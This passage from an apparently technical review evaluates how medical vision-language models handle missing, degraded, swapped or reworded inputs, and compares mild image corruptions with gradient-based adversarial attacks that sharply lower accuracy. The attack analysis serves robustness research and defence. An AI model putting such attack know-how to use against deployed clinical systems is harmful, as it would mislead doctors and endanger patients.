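| GPT-5 | 80.9% / 67.6% | 86.6% / 82.9% | 66.3% / 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 65.0% | 84.8% / 74.9% | 67.4% / 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% / 67.0% | 84.8% / 82.7% | 61.7% / 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% / 66.5% | 80.5% / 78.4% | 58.9% / 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% / 37.3% | 69.9% / 68.9% | 46.3% / 3.4% |

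On JAMA, GPT-5 has a relative robustness of 0.96 even when every image is missing. MedQ-Deg models averaged only about 0.91 on images that radiologists could still read. A corruption test built on the JAMA questions would therefore be almost useless for measuring how well GPT-5 handles bad images.

The 175 selected questions also show that screening by people is not enough. Clinicians saw no way to answer them from the text, yet four of the five models scored well above 20%. The radiologists' screening of MedQ-Deg may also have missed cues that only a model would pick up. If the average no-image baseline on MedQ-Deg were 40%, for example, the 5.8-point loss at the heavier level would be 27% of the visual gain.

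GPT-4o scored 3.4%, far below chance, because it often refused to answer when the image was missing. Refusing is sensible, but it lowers the no-image baseline and so inflates visual gain. GPT-4o's gain of nearly 30 points on NEJM, twice that of any other model in the table, is probably due largely to refusals.

Gu and colleagues also combine their tests into one robustness score. Its first component falls as accuracy drops after the images are removed, so a model that ignored images would get the maximum score on it. The second component penalizes above-chance accuracy without images on the 175 questions, so the two components reward opposite behavior.

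Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found similar results for slightly newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. That ratio is not corrected for guessing. The VQA-RAD questions in the study are all yes/no, so a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

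The paper also says that, in every case, accuracy without images was larger than the extra accuracy the images added. Its results on MedXpertQA, which has five options per question, include a slight exception. GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them, a gain of 21.6 points, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without and 77.8% with, a gain of 39.9 points.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on the public questions and answers from ReXVQA, a very large set of chest X-ray questions, without the images. On held-out questions it ranked first, beating the leading multimodal models and outscoring radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that the text of the questions contains clues to the answers. It doesn't show that the multimodal models use those clues, because they had no such training on the dataset.

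The no-image baseline also depends on the prompt. On three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when it received the question as if an image were attached. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works differently in the two situations, though some of the drop could also come from refusals or greater caution. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different gains from the image because they worded the no-image prompt differently.

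### Shuffled options, swapped images and invented rationales

Gu and colleagues next shuffled the answer options of the 175 image-dependent questions. Without the image, accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0% for GPT-5, from 37.1% to 33.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 37.7% to 31.4% for o3, while o4-mini stayed at 33.7%. With the image, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.9% for GPT-5, from 67.4% to 70.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 61.7% to 64.0% for o3. It barely changed for GPT-4o and fell from 58.9% to 55.4% for o4-mini. On 175 questions, a change of 5 points is about nine answers, so chance could account for most of these differences. Gu and colleagues write in the abstract that leading systems "flip answers under trivial prompt changes". The paper's accuracy figures can't establish this, because they show only the net change, which is small when the image is present.

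The order of options can greatly affect a smaller model's answers, even with a clean image. Hao and Floresca asked MedGemma 120 yes/no questions from VQA-RAD, with "I don't know" as the last option. It answered "No" to 65.8% of them. When they reversed the order of the options, it answered "Yes" to 77.5% of the same questions and images.

In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Replacing all four lowered GPT-5's accuracy without the image from 37.7% to 20.0%, which is exactly chance. The original options must have carried some information about the answer, perhaps because the model had seen the questions in training or had learned which diagnoses tend to appear together in exams. With the image, the same change raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, since the irrelevant options were easy to rule out.

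Gu and colleagues also took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that matched a different option, so that the correct answer changed. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% for GPT-5, from 80.8% to 47.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 76.7% to 52.5% for o3 and from 71.7% to 37.5% for o4-mini, but rose from 36.7% to 41.7% for GPT-4o. The researchers read the falls as a sign that models match familiar images to familiar answers, but concede that the new images may simply be harder. GPT-5 still picked the option that fitted the new image about half the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing, so the image clearly influenced its answers.

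The evidence on invented rationales is weaker. Gu and colleagues found models justifying correct answers with features that weren't in the image, even when there was no image. They give examples but no rates, so their work doesn't show how common the problem is or which model is most prone to it. They also found that asking for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions from NEJM and VQA-RAD lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points.

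### Rephrased questions

Rewording a question is also a mild shift if the meaning and the correct answer stay the same. In *Knowing or Guessing?*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of rewording with RoMed, a dataset of 144,000 questions based on VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA and rephrased at three levels. Word-level changes replace individual words, sentence-level changes rewrite the sentence, and semantic-level changes ask for the same medical knowledge in a different way. GPT-4o wrote the new versions with help from two medical models.

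For open questions, Jiang and colleagues report recall, which is usually the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. The table shows their results for one version of LLaVA-Med.

| Dataset | Recall, original | Recall, rephrased | Drop in points | Relative loss | Closed accuracy, original to rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 51.6% | 26.5% | 25.1 | 49% | 75.4% to 61.9% |
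| SLAKE | 82.2% | 52.1% | 30.1 | 37% | 82.7% to 72.1% |
| PathVQA | 33.2% | 22.3% | 10.9 | 33% | 89.5% to 68.4% |

The paper's summary reports a 40% decline in recall, and its main text reports a drop of nearly 50% on VQA-RAD. Both figures are relative, and the largest absolute drop is 30 points, on SLAKE.

These losses are far larger than those from mild image damage in MedQ-Deg, but part of them may come from how Jiang and colleagues built the test. GPT-4o wrote new answers as well as new questions. If a reference answer grew from "right lung" to a full sentence, word-matching recall would fall even when a model's answer was still right. GPT-4o also made the final check that each rephrased question required the same knowledge as the original, and Jiang and colleagues mention no review by clinicians. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 21 points on the closed questions, which avoid the word-matching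 problem, so a good part of the weakness is probably real.

It also fits the training data. LLaVA-Med was fine-tuned on datasets that repeat the same wordings, and SLAKE's 4,866 English training questions contain only 579 different ones. A model can do well on such data by linking a familiar phrase to its usual answer. Adding reworded questions to ordinary fine-tuning helped only slightly, but Jiang and colleagues raised recall on the rephrased VQA-RAD questions from 26.5% to 48.1% with a method that also trains the model to represent all versions of a question similarly.

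### Added clinical context

In practice, a model often receives notes from the patient's record as well as a question. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to decide whether each of 1,000 chest X-rays was abnormal. Half of the X-rays were normal, and each came with text from the patient's radiology record.

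On this task, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 83% with matching image and text, and 83% with the text alone. With the image alone, they scored 67% and 68%. MedGemma scored slightly higher without the image (81%) than with it (76%). These models would have appeared almost perfectly robust in any test of image corruption in this setting.

Restrepo and colleagues then swapped in text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. Accuracy, judged by the image, fell to between 17% and 34% across all eight models, with GPT-5 at 18% and Gemini 3 Pro at 17%. When they swapped the image instead, GPT-5 still gave the answer that matched the text 82% of the time. An instruction to put the image first made no meaningful difference.

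They conclude that text overrides visual evidence. The models clearly followed the text, but this may have been reasonable. A radiologist's written findings are strong evidence about an X-ray, and software extracts the standard labels for these images from the reports. A doctor with no reason to suspect a mix-up might trust the report too. The swap also reverses the meaning of the text, so it is not a mild shift.

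Their other two tests are closer to one. In the first, they placed up to five older reports, such as those for a knee X-ray or a brain MRI, before the current case. Each was written to suggest the opposite of the current finding. GPT-5 fell only from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro from 86% to 85%. MedGemma fell from 84% to 80%, its successor MedGemma 1.5 from 85% to 71%, and LLaVA 1.5 from 79% to 66%. One of the five reports was for an earlier chest X-ray and contradicted the current one. A doctor would consider that report relevant, so it may explain part of the drops.

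In the second, they gave each model the same task in four wordings and measured the agreement among its answers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With the older reports included, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.96, GPT-5 0.95, MedGemma 0.67 and LLaVA 1.5 0.23. In the experiments with swapped images and text, the two leading models scored lower, at 0.76 and 0.75, and Janus-Pro scored 0.05, barely above chance.

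### Whether the same models are fragile in both ways

These studies do not establish whether models that are sensitive to wording are also sensitive to image quality. RoMed changes only the text, MedQ-Deg changes only the images, and Restrepo and colleagues swap or remove images but do not blur or darken them.

Hao and Floresca altered both the images and the wording for the same model and the same 128 VQA-RAD questions. Of the questions it had originally answered correctly, MedGemma still answered 87.5% correctly when words were replaced with synonyms at the highest rate, 43.8% when characters were scrambled at a rate of 50%, and 67.2% when image noise was at the eighth of 14 steps. MedGemma is therefore vulnerable to changes in both the image and the question, but the image and text changes have no common scale of severity, and a person might also struggle to read a question with half its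 characters scrambled. Hao and Floresca also do not report whether the same questions fail under noise and rewording.

Comparing models across studies suggests that those least affected by image degradation are not always the most consistent across wordings. Janus-Pro lost the least accuracy of all 40 models at the heavier level of MedQ-Deg, 3.1 points, but was the least consistent across wordings in one of the two comparisons by Restrepo and colleagues. GPT-5 was among the most consistent across wordings and lost 6.0 points in MedQ-Deg. This is weak evidence because it comes from only two models and the studies used different tasks.

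Models that are more robust to changes in the image may be less robust to changes in wording, because a model that relies mostly on the text can lose little accuracy when the image changes but more when the question is reworded. A study that altered both would therefore also need to measure each model's visual gain, to separate models that read damaged images well from models that hardly use them.

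## Do models notice that an image is degraded?

Models often don't notice that an image is degraded. In MedQ-Deg, models were more consistent than accurate, and the gap widened as image quality fell. When Cheng and colleagues showed models images that were too distorted to read, the models flagged fewer than one in five on average.

A model should become less confident when an image is harder to read but still legible, as in a mild shift, and should decline to answer when nobody could read the image. These are separate abilities, and MedQ-Deg measures only confidence, because its single-letter answer format left models no way to decline.

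### Confidence as agreement between repeated answers

Liu and colleagues asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). They then used entropy to measure how evenly the ten answers were spread over the options. Entropy is 0 when all the answers agree and reaches its maximum, ln K for K options, when they are spread equally.

Suppose a question has four options and a model answers A eight times and B twice. The entropy H and the confidence C are

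H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

C = 1 − H/ln 4 ≈ 1 − 0.50/1.39 ≈ 0.64

Calibration shift is average confidence over all questions minus accuracy. If average confidence is 0.80 and accuracy is 0.60, the shift is 0.20. A positive shift counts as overconfidence.

The shift was positive for all 40 models at every level of image quality, and it rose from the clean images to the heavily degraded ones. Liu and colleagues call this the "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect", after the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. Weaker models were generally more overconfident on the heavily degraded images.

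Both findings follow partly from how calibration shift is calculated, because accuracy is one of its two terms. If a model's confidence stays the same while its accuracy falls by 5.8 points, the average loss at the heavier level, its calibration shift rises by 0.058. The rise therefore shows that confidence did not fall as much as accuracy, but not that models became more confident. Liu and colleagues plot the shifts but don't tabulate them, so it is hard to tell whether the shifts rose by more than accuracy fell.

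The same applies to comparisons between models. On heavily degraded images, GPT-5 scored 64.3% and DeepSeek-VL2 scored 42.8%. If both had an average confidence of 0.90, their shifts would be 0.26 and 0.47, so DeepSeek-VL2 would look almost twice as overconfident even though the two models were equally consistent.

### Consistency and the chance of being right

A calibration shift of zero does not mean that a model is well calibrated in the usual sense. If a model is right 80% of the time and its answers to every question split eight to two, its agreement matches its accuracy, but its confidence is 0.64 and its shift is −0.16. A model that guessed at random among four options would have an average confidence of about 0.12 over ten tries and an accuracy of 0.25, so it would also count as underconfident.

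This flaw makes the main result more convincing, because the scale tends to understate confidence when answers are split, and all 40 models still scored as overconfident. They must often have repeated the same wrong answer.

A model can repeat an answer for reasons other than misplaced certainty, though. At a temperature of zero, a model gives the same answer every time, so its confidence is 1 and its calibration shift is its error rate. A model that answers from the question alone will also be equally consistent on good and degraded images.

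*Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) measures confidence without repeated sampling. It takes the larger of the probabilities a model assigns to "yes" and "no", so the lowest possible value is 0.5. Average confidence was around 0.79 when the models received no image or a black one, and 0.90 when they received a random image from the same benchmark. The black-image result is stronger evidence that models don't notice a bad input, because a black image contains no information to support an answer. A random image may be a legible X-ray of another patient, and the model may have no way to tell that it is the wrong one.

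Neither measure is based on the confidence a model states in words, which is what a doctor using a chatbot would see. For example, a model could give the same answer ten times and describe it as uncertain each time.

### Images that nobody could read

Cheng and colleagues showed the models images made unreadable by strong artefacts, asked the usual question about disease, and sorted the responses by hand. A response counted as a detection only if it flagged poor image quality. The average detection rate was 19.4% for brain MRI, 12.8% for OCT and 11.5% for chest X-rays.

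These averages cover very different cases. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of MRI images with strong noise and none of those with strong rotation. Including rotation lowers the average detection rate, but whether it belongs in this test is debatable, since a doctor can turn the scan back and Cheng and colleagues note that rotation alters only the orientation. On MRI images with strong motion, the same version of Claude flagged 82.5% and GPT-4o flagged 23.0%.

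The prompt made a similarly large difference. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of noisy MRI images when it could answer freely and 5.1% when it had to give a structured output. (The paper gives the same 62.9%, with the same confidence interval, for images with strong motion, so one figure may be an error.) The structured prompt allowed only a category such as "diseased" or "normal", so a model had to disobey it to report a bad image. The 5.1% is therefore weak evidence about whether the model could tell. The low rate still matters for hospital software, which often needs answers in a fixed format.

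Detection was better on real photographs. Cheng and colleagues also used 100 retinal photographs that ophthalmologists had labelled ungradable, and MedGemma flagged 78.0% of them. But MedGemma also lost the most accuracy on photographs that were poor but readable, a relative drop of 41%. It may have flagged many of those too, which would have lowered its accuracy because the scoring counted a warning about image quality as a wrong answer. The 78.0% detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms on readable images.

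### Offering "I don't know" as an option

In the tests by Hao and Floresca, MedGemma could explicitly decline to answer by choosing "I don't know". Besides VQA-RAD, they used photographs of retinas and skin lesions, again starting only from correct, confident answers. For each dataset, they found the level of damage at which the share of such answers was no higher than a model could reach by always giving the same answer.

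At that point, MedGemma still answered every question about skin lesions under both noise and blur, and about 64% of its answers were wrong. On VQA-RAD it still answered about 85% of the questions. On the retinal photographs it answered 65% under noise but only 16% under blur, which looks like sensible caution.

The results on black images cast doubt on that reading. MedGemma chose "I don't know" for all 256 black retinal images when that option came last, and for none when Hao and Floresca moved it to the beginning or middle of the list. For skin lesions, it chose actinic keratosis, the first option, for all 346 black images. Another model, Ovis, chose "I don't know" for every retinal photograph, though none had been degraded. Declining to answer is evidence that a model has recognised a bad image only if the model answers when the image is good and the order of the options makes no difference.

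### Fluent answers without evidence

In *MedVIGIL*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 300 cases. Radiologists wrote the answer options for each question, including one for rejecting the question or noting that the evidence is inadequate. The researchers call it a silent failure when that option is correct and the model picks another.

The main silent-failure rate comes from questions with a false premise, such as those about a finding the image contradicts. Claude Opus 4.7 failed on 22.0% of these, GPT-5.5 on 36.8%, GPT-4o on 53.0% and Qwen3.5-9B on 62.8%. A radiologist who had not helped build the test failed on 5.8%. The images in this part were intact, so the rates measure how readily a model accepts a misleading question and do not directly measure how it handles blur or noise.

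Another part of the test is closer to image degradation. Jiang and colleagues covered the region containing the answer with a grey box, which made declining the correct response, and compared the results with those for images showing only that region. Gemini 3 Flash was 41.1 points more accurate when the region was visible. It evidently used the region but often still answered when the region was covered. The radiologist's gap was only 4.5 points, because they read the region when it was visible and declined when it wasn't.

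Jiang and colleagues also blurred the 300 original images in steps and found the point at which less than a fifth of the image's contribution to accuracy remained. GPT-4o reached this point at the strongest blur, 64 pixels wide, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 32 and the larger Qwen3.5 model at 16. The researchers think that beyond this point, models answer from language alone. But without an image, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 9.1% and GPT-4o about 5%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The most likely explanation is that these two models chose the option to decline, which this part of the test marks as wrong. If so, they recognised that the image was missing and did not simply answer from language.

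*MedVIGIL* explicitly leaves out artefacts that affect the whole image but may leave it usable for diagnosis, so it does not test mild shift.

### Asking directly about image quality

A model might identify a degraded image when asked, even if it does not flag the problem unprompted. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) asked 16 open models to rate images from 1 to 5. The images came from MediMeta-C, a collection of microscope images, mammograms, chest X-rays and retinal images with seven types of corruption at five severity levels.

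Averaged over all severity levels, pixelation lowered the ratings by 20.6%, from about 3.3 to 2.6, and changes in brightness lowered them by 0.8%. Pixelation also moved the models' internal representation of the images about eight times as far as brightness did. The models therefore detect some kinds of damage. The small effect of brightness may be appropriate, since changes of that kind reduced accuracy the least in MedQ-Deg. However, Ouaari and colleagues did not compare the ratings with clinicians' ratings, so it is unclear how large the reductions should have been.

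Some ratings rose when they should have fallen. InternVL-14B rated mammograms 31.4% higher after the researchers added impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Ouaari and colleagues suggest that the model may mistake the specks for calcifications, the small bright deposits that radiologists look for in a mammogram. Average ratings for undamaged images also ranged from 1.5 to 4.0 across models, so a hospital could not use the same cut-off for all of them.

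Irrelevant text could affect the models' ratings more than visible damage did. Telling the models that a clean image came from a world-class institution raised their ratings by 17.2% on average, and telling them that it came from an old device lowered them by 14.7%. For MedGemma-27B, the drop for the old device was 37.7%. The added sentences raised InternVL-8B's ratings of one set of mammograms by 95.6% on average, even though some of the sentences were unflattering, so the presence of an extra sentence may have mattered more there than its content.

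### What a threshold or a quality check could catch

A hospital could withhold any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. This can work even if the model is overconfident. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions, with a confidence of 0.95 whenever it is right and 0.85 whenever it is wrong. Its calibration shift is 0.31, but a threshold of 0.90 would withhold every wrong answer and no right ones. A threshold works if wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones, which calibration shift doesn't measure.

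Hao and Floresca's results allow a rough test of withholding low-confidence answers. At the eighth of 14 noise steps on VQA-RAD, MedGemma declined 20 of 128 questions, answered 86 correctly and got 22 wrong. Their cut-off for a confident answer corresponds to a probability of roughly 91% on one option. Withholding answers below it would have removed 14 of the 22 errors, but also at least 22 correct answers. The error rate among the remaining answers would have fallen from 20% to about 11%. At heavier levels of blur on the skin images, 78.5% of the wrong answers were above the cut-off.

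A threshold therefore catches low-confidence errors but misses confident ones. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain*, an ICML 2026 study of four medical models, also found confident wrong answers under image corruption, garbled text and mismatched images. It proposes adding a small component that accounts for the condition of the input and can answer, ask for clarification or decline.

The alternative is to check the image before it reaches the model, as Cheng and colleagues suggest. Such a check could stop unreadable images and catch scans that are upside down or show the wrong body part. General vision-language models are poorly suited to this, though a purpose-built quality detector might do better. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 general models on basic checks of this kind and found them unreliable, with several reporting problems in normal images.

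Even a perfect readability check would accept every mildly shifted image, because these images are readable by definition. A stricter check would reject images that doctors can use. At the heavier level of MedQ-Deg, models answered about 56 of every 100 questions correctly, roughly six fewer than on clean images. Rejecting all these images would prevent the six extra errors but also withhold the 56 correct answers.

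## How do mild corruptions compare with adversarial attacks?

Adversarial attacks can lower accuracy far more than mild corruptions, even when they change each pixel less. In medical VQA, an attack lowered the accuracy of fine-tuned models from about 95% to about 26%, while mild corruptions typically lowered accuracy by one to six points. The smaller loss is still more worrying for ordinary use, because it happens without an attacker.

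### The worst case and the average

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define both kinds of robustness through the error set E, which contains every image that a model gets wrong. In medical VQA, E also depends on the question. Let p be the distribution of clean images, q the distribution of corrupted images, and d(x, E) the distance from an image x to the nearest image in E. Then

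corruption robustness = P(x ∉ E), with x drawn from q

adversarial robustness = P(d(x, E) > ε), with x drawn from p

Corruption robustness is a model's accuracy on corrupted images. Adversarial robustness is the share of clean images that have no image within distance ε that the model gets wrong. The tester chooses the distribution of corrupted images, q, without reference to the model, but the nearest error to a clean image depends on the model.

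Suppose there are 10,000 possible small changes to a chest X-ray and a model answers wrongly after only one of them. If a test picks changes at random, the model will be right 99.99% of the time. An attack that finds the one harmful change will, just as accurately, score the model as wrong on that X-ray.

Scanner noise, patient movement and export software don't depend on a model's weights. Accuracy under corruption therefore estimates how often the model would fail in a hospital, as long as the test's corruptions resemble the hospital's. Accuracy under attack doesn't estimate that rate, but it matters for security when somebody has both a reason and the means to tamper with an image.

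Attack results are also less certain than corruption results. Finding the smallest change that causes an error is computationally intractable for large networks, so researchers report the strongest attack they can find. A model's true worst-case accuracy may therefore be lower than the published figure.

### A linear example

Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" according to a score that adds up the pixels of a 224 by 224 greyscale image, each multiplied by a weight. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. All the weights have the same size w, but some are positive and some negative:

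score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d, with |wᵢ| = w and d = 224 × 224 = 50,176

An attacker who knows the weights and may change each pixel by at most e will brighten the pixels with positive weights and darken the others. Every pixel then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total change is

d × w × e = 50,176we

Random noise with standard deviation e changes the pixels by similar amounts, but the direction of each change has nothing to do with the weights, so most of the effects cancel. The variances add up to d × w²e², which gives the score a standard deviation of

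√d × w × e = 224we

The worst-case change therefore moves the score 224 times as far as the noise typically does. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is visible as grain, typically moves the score as far as an attack that changes each pixel by 0.05/224 ≈ 0.00022, or about 0.06 of one grey level in 255. An ordinary image file can't store such a small change, but an attacker could get the same effect by changing about 2,900 of the 50,176 pixels by one grey level each. An attack of one grey level on every pixel would match noise with a standard deviation of 0.88, which would obscure the image.

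This is why the size of the pixel changes alone is not enough to rank the two kinds of change. Brightening every pixel by e moves the score by e times the sum of the weights. This effect ranges from zero, when the positive and negative weights balance, to as much as the attack's, when all the weights are positive.

The ratio is 224 only if the weights are equal. If only a patch of 24 by 24 pixels had any weight, the ratio would be √576 = 24. Real models are also nonlinear, so the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others. Unlike random noise, blur and rotation change neighbouring pixels together, in ways that depend on the image's content, so their effects need not cancel. The example explains why faint noise can be harmless to a model that is easy to attack, but it does not predict the damage from motion or a change of resolution.

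### From linear scores to neural networks

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of this result. If the smallest change that alters a linear classifier's answer has length r, a change in a random direction must have length on the order of √d × r to do the same. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries, the surfaces separating one answer from another, curve only slightly.

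Fawzi and colleagues also analysed an intermediate case where an attacker can combine only m randomly chosen directions. The change then needs a length of about √(d/m) × r. If m is 1% of d, or about 500 of the 50,176 directions for the 224 by 224 image, this length is only ten times the worst case. They tested the formula on four combinations of network and image collection, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of d. The measured lengths were on average within 10% of the prediction.

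Even a brief search for harmful changes can therefore do much more damage than random changes. This may help explain why Chen and colleagues, who searched for harmful combinations of shading, display and export settings, found much larger losses than tests with fixed corruptions. The comparison is loose because those settings are not random directions. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the theory to noise that affects only some pixels, rounding errors and noise that is correlated between pixels. These are closer to what happens in a scanner, but they don't include rotation or patient movement.

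Ford and colleagues approached the same geometry from the other side and asked what a model's errors in noise imply about attacks. Suppose that adding noise with standard deviation σ to an image makes a linear model wrong a fraction μ of the time. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

d(x, E) = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.23. On a small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values, a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 away from the original. An error rate of only 1% in the noise thus implies an error that is about 24 times closer than the noisy copies.

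For the linear model in the earlier example, with noise of 0.05, a 1% error rate would mean that the nearest error is about 0.12 away. A change of that size, spread evenly over the pixels, would alter each one by 0.13 of a grey level.

Ford and colleagues tested this prediction on networks trained on two standard photograph collections. They estimated each image's distance to the nearest error and compared it with the noise level that produced a 1% error rate. Most images were near the predicted line. They found the distances by search, so some of the true distances may be shorter.

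Part of the argument needs no assumption about the model. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the normal distribution, implies that if a model is wrong on a fraction μ of an image's noisy copies, with μ below one half, at least half of those copies are within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This result applies to the noisy copies, not the clean original, but it shows how little a noise test can guarantee. Changing every pixel of the 224 by 224 image by one grey level moves the image a distance of 0.88. With σ = 0.05, a typical noisy copy would have no error within that distance only if the error rate in the noise were below about one in 10⁶⁸, which no test set could verify.

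A model that makes even occasional errors under noise is almost certainly easy to attack too, but a model that fails an attack test may still handle noise well.

The argument covers Gaussian noise, and Ford and colleagues found a more complicated relationship for other corruptions, such as fog and changes in contrast. They also found a large loss of accuracy without any attack. A network trained on noisy photographs was right on 57% of test images with the heaviest noise, but on only 10% after those images were compressed. The compression is hard to see, but it probably changed the texture of the noise so that it no longer matched the noise in training. An ordinarily trained network lost much less to compression, falling from 40.3% to 36.6% on average over five levels of the same noise. A processing step that looks harmless can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, though these results don't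 show that this is typical.

### The measured gap in medical VQA

The largest published gap comes from Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMed-R1*. They fine-tuned two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL-4B on 71,333 questions from OmniMedVQA and tested them on 17,662 others. One version answers directly, and the other writes out its reasoning first. The attack used the model's gradients to find small harmful changes to the image.

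| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned, direct answers | 95.4% | 26.1% | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned, written reasoning | 94.3% | 25.1% | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, not fine-tuned | 78.0% | 59.5% | 18.5 |
| MedGemma-4B, not fine-tuned | 68.8% | 54.4% | 14.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL-4B's clean accuracy by 17 points and lowered its accuracy under attack by 33. A hospital that chose between the two versions by their clean scores would pick the one that is much easier to attack. (Versions that also trained on attacked images stayed above 82% under attack.)

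It is unclear how visible the changes in the evaluation were, because Pramana and colleagues give a size limit only for the attacks used in training. The models without fine-tuning have whole-number accuracy percentages for every kind of imaging, which suggests about 100 questions per kind. Sampling error with that many questions could not produce a gap of 33 points, but the attack may have worked better on models that had learned to answer in one fixed format. A fully successful attack should also push accuracy towards zero, because it steers the model away from the correct answer. The fine-tuned models instead scored 25–26%, about what guessing would score on questions with four options.

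Other work confirms that medical models are vulnerable to attack, though the drop in accuracy varies. A case study in *SoK* (2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, reports accuracies of 41.7%, 32.7% and 16.7% under attacks that steer a medical model towards a chosen wrong answer.

Mild corruptions cause much smaller losses than adversarial attacks. Fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B's loss under attack was about 12 times the average loss of the 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested at the heavier level of degradation, but this compares different models and questions.

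MedGemma allows a closer comparison because Cui and colleagues also tested it on OmniMedVQA. Its score fell by 3.1 points under their corruptions and by 14.4 points under the attack by Pramana and colleagues. The two studies used different question samples and possibly different sizes of the model.

A severe enough corruption can do more damage than an attack. In tests by Saxena and colleagues on the general images of MMBench, Qwen3-VL-4B lost 26.3 points under the worst of 133 alterations, more than the 18.5 points it lost to the attack on medical questions. It lost 7.0 points under the worst light corruption. Unlike an attack, a heavy corruption doesn't have to stay within a small limit.

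### Both tests on the same model

None of these studies ran both an attack and a broad set of mild corruptions on the same medical VQA model and questions. Pramana and colleagues did not test corruptions, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues tested attacks. The available direct comparisons use random noise as the only corruption, or test classifiers rather than VQA models.

Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, compared how an adversarial attack and Gaussian noise affect models' answers to questions about everyday photographs. Neither could change a pixel by more than 4 grey levels out of 255. On questions about how objects relate to each other, such as which is to the left, the attack lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 from 57.3% to 35.9% and that of Gemma-4 from 53.3% to 37.7%. The noise never lowered accuracy by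 more than 0.24 percentage points for any of the five models tested, on any type of question.

The result supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the weakness is specific to attacks and does not extend to image corruption in general. The noise had a standard deviation of two grey levels, about a sixth of the 0.05 in the linear example, and was too faint to represent a noisy scan. In that example, noise this weak would typically move the score 448 times less than the attack, so the theory predicts almost no loss. The experiment did not include blur, rotation or compression.

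Banerjee and Saifuddin also attacked models on medical questions, but they report no comparison with noise for these tests. On chest X-ray questions from ReXVQA, MedGemma's score fell from 85.9% to 74.1% and Gemma-4's from 76.4% to 17.4%. On MedXpertQA, MedGemma's score fell only from 26.9% to 25.5%, because the images had contributed little to it before the attack. A model that barely uses an image looks robust to both attacks and blur.

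The Gemma-4 results also show that an attack can fall far short of the worst case. The first attack limited the change to each pixel, while a second limited the total change to the image. The second limit allowed every altered image that the first attack could have produced, so the worst change within it must be at least as harmful. Yet the second attack left Gemma-4 with 54.8% accuracy on ReXVQA, compared with 17.4% for the first, so it missed much more harmful changes. One reason may be that both attacks tried to disturb the encoder's features rather than directly cause wrong answers.

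The closest comparison on medical questions comes from *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026), which tested a version of LLaVA-Med whose image encoder converts a picture into a sequence of codes. An attack on the encoder, computed without the question or the answer, left only 1% of the model's answers correct. Random changes with the same maximum size per pixel were harmless, although they altered 75% of the codes.

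A second attack with the same pixel limit changed nearly all the codes but left 98% of the answers intact. It moved the encoder's internal features only about half as far as the harmful attack did. So even among attacks, the permitted size of the pixel change is a poor guide to harm. The test used only 20 images from each of three datasets, but a difference between 1% and 98% is far too large to be chance.

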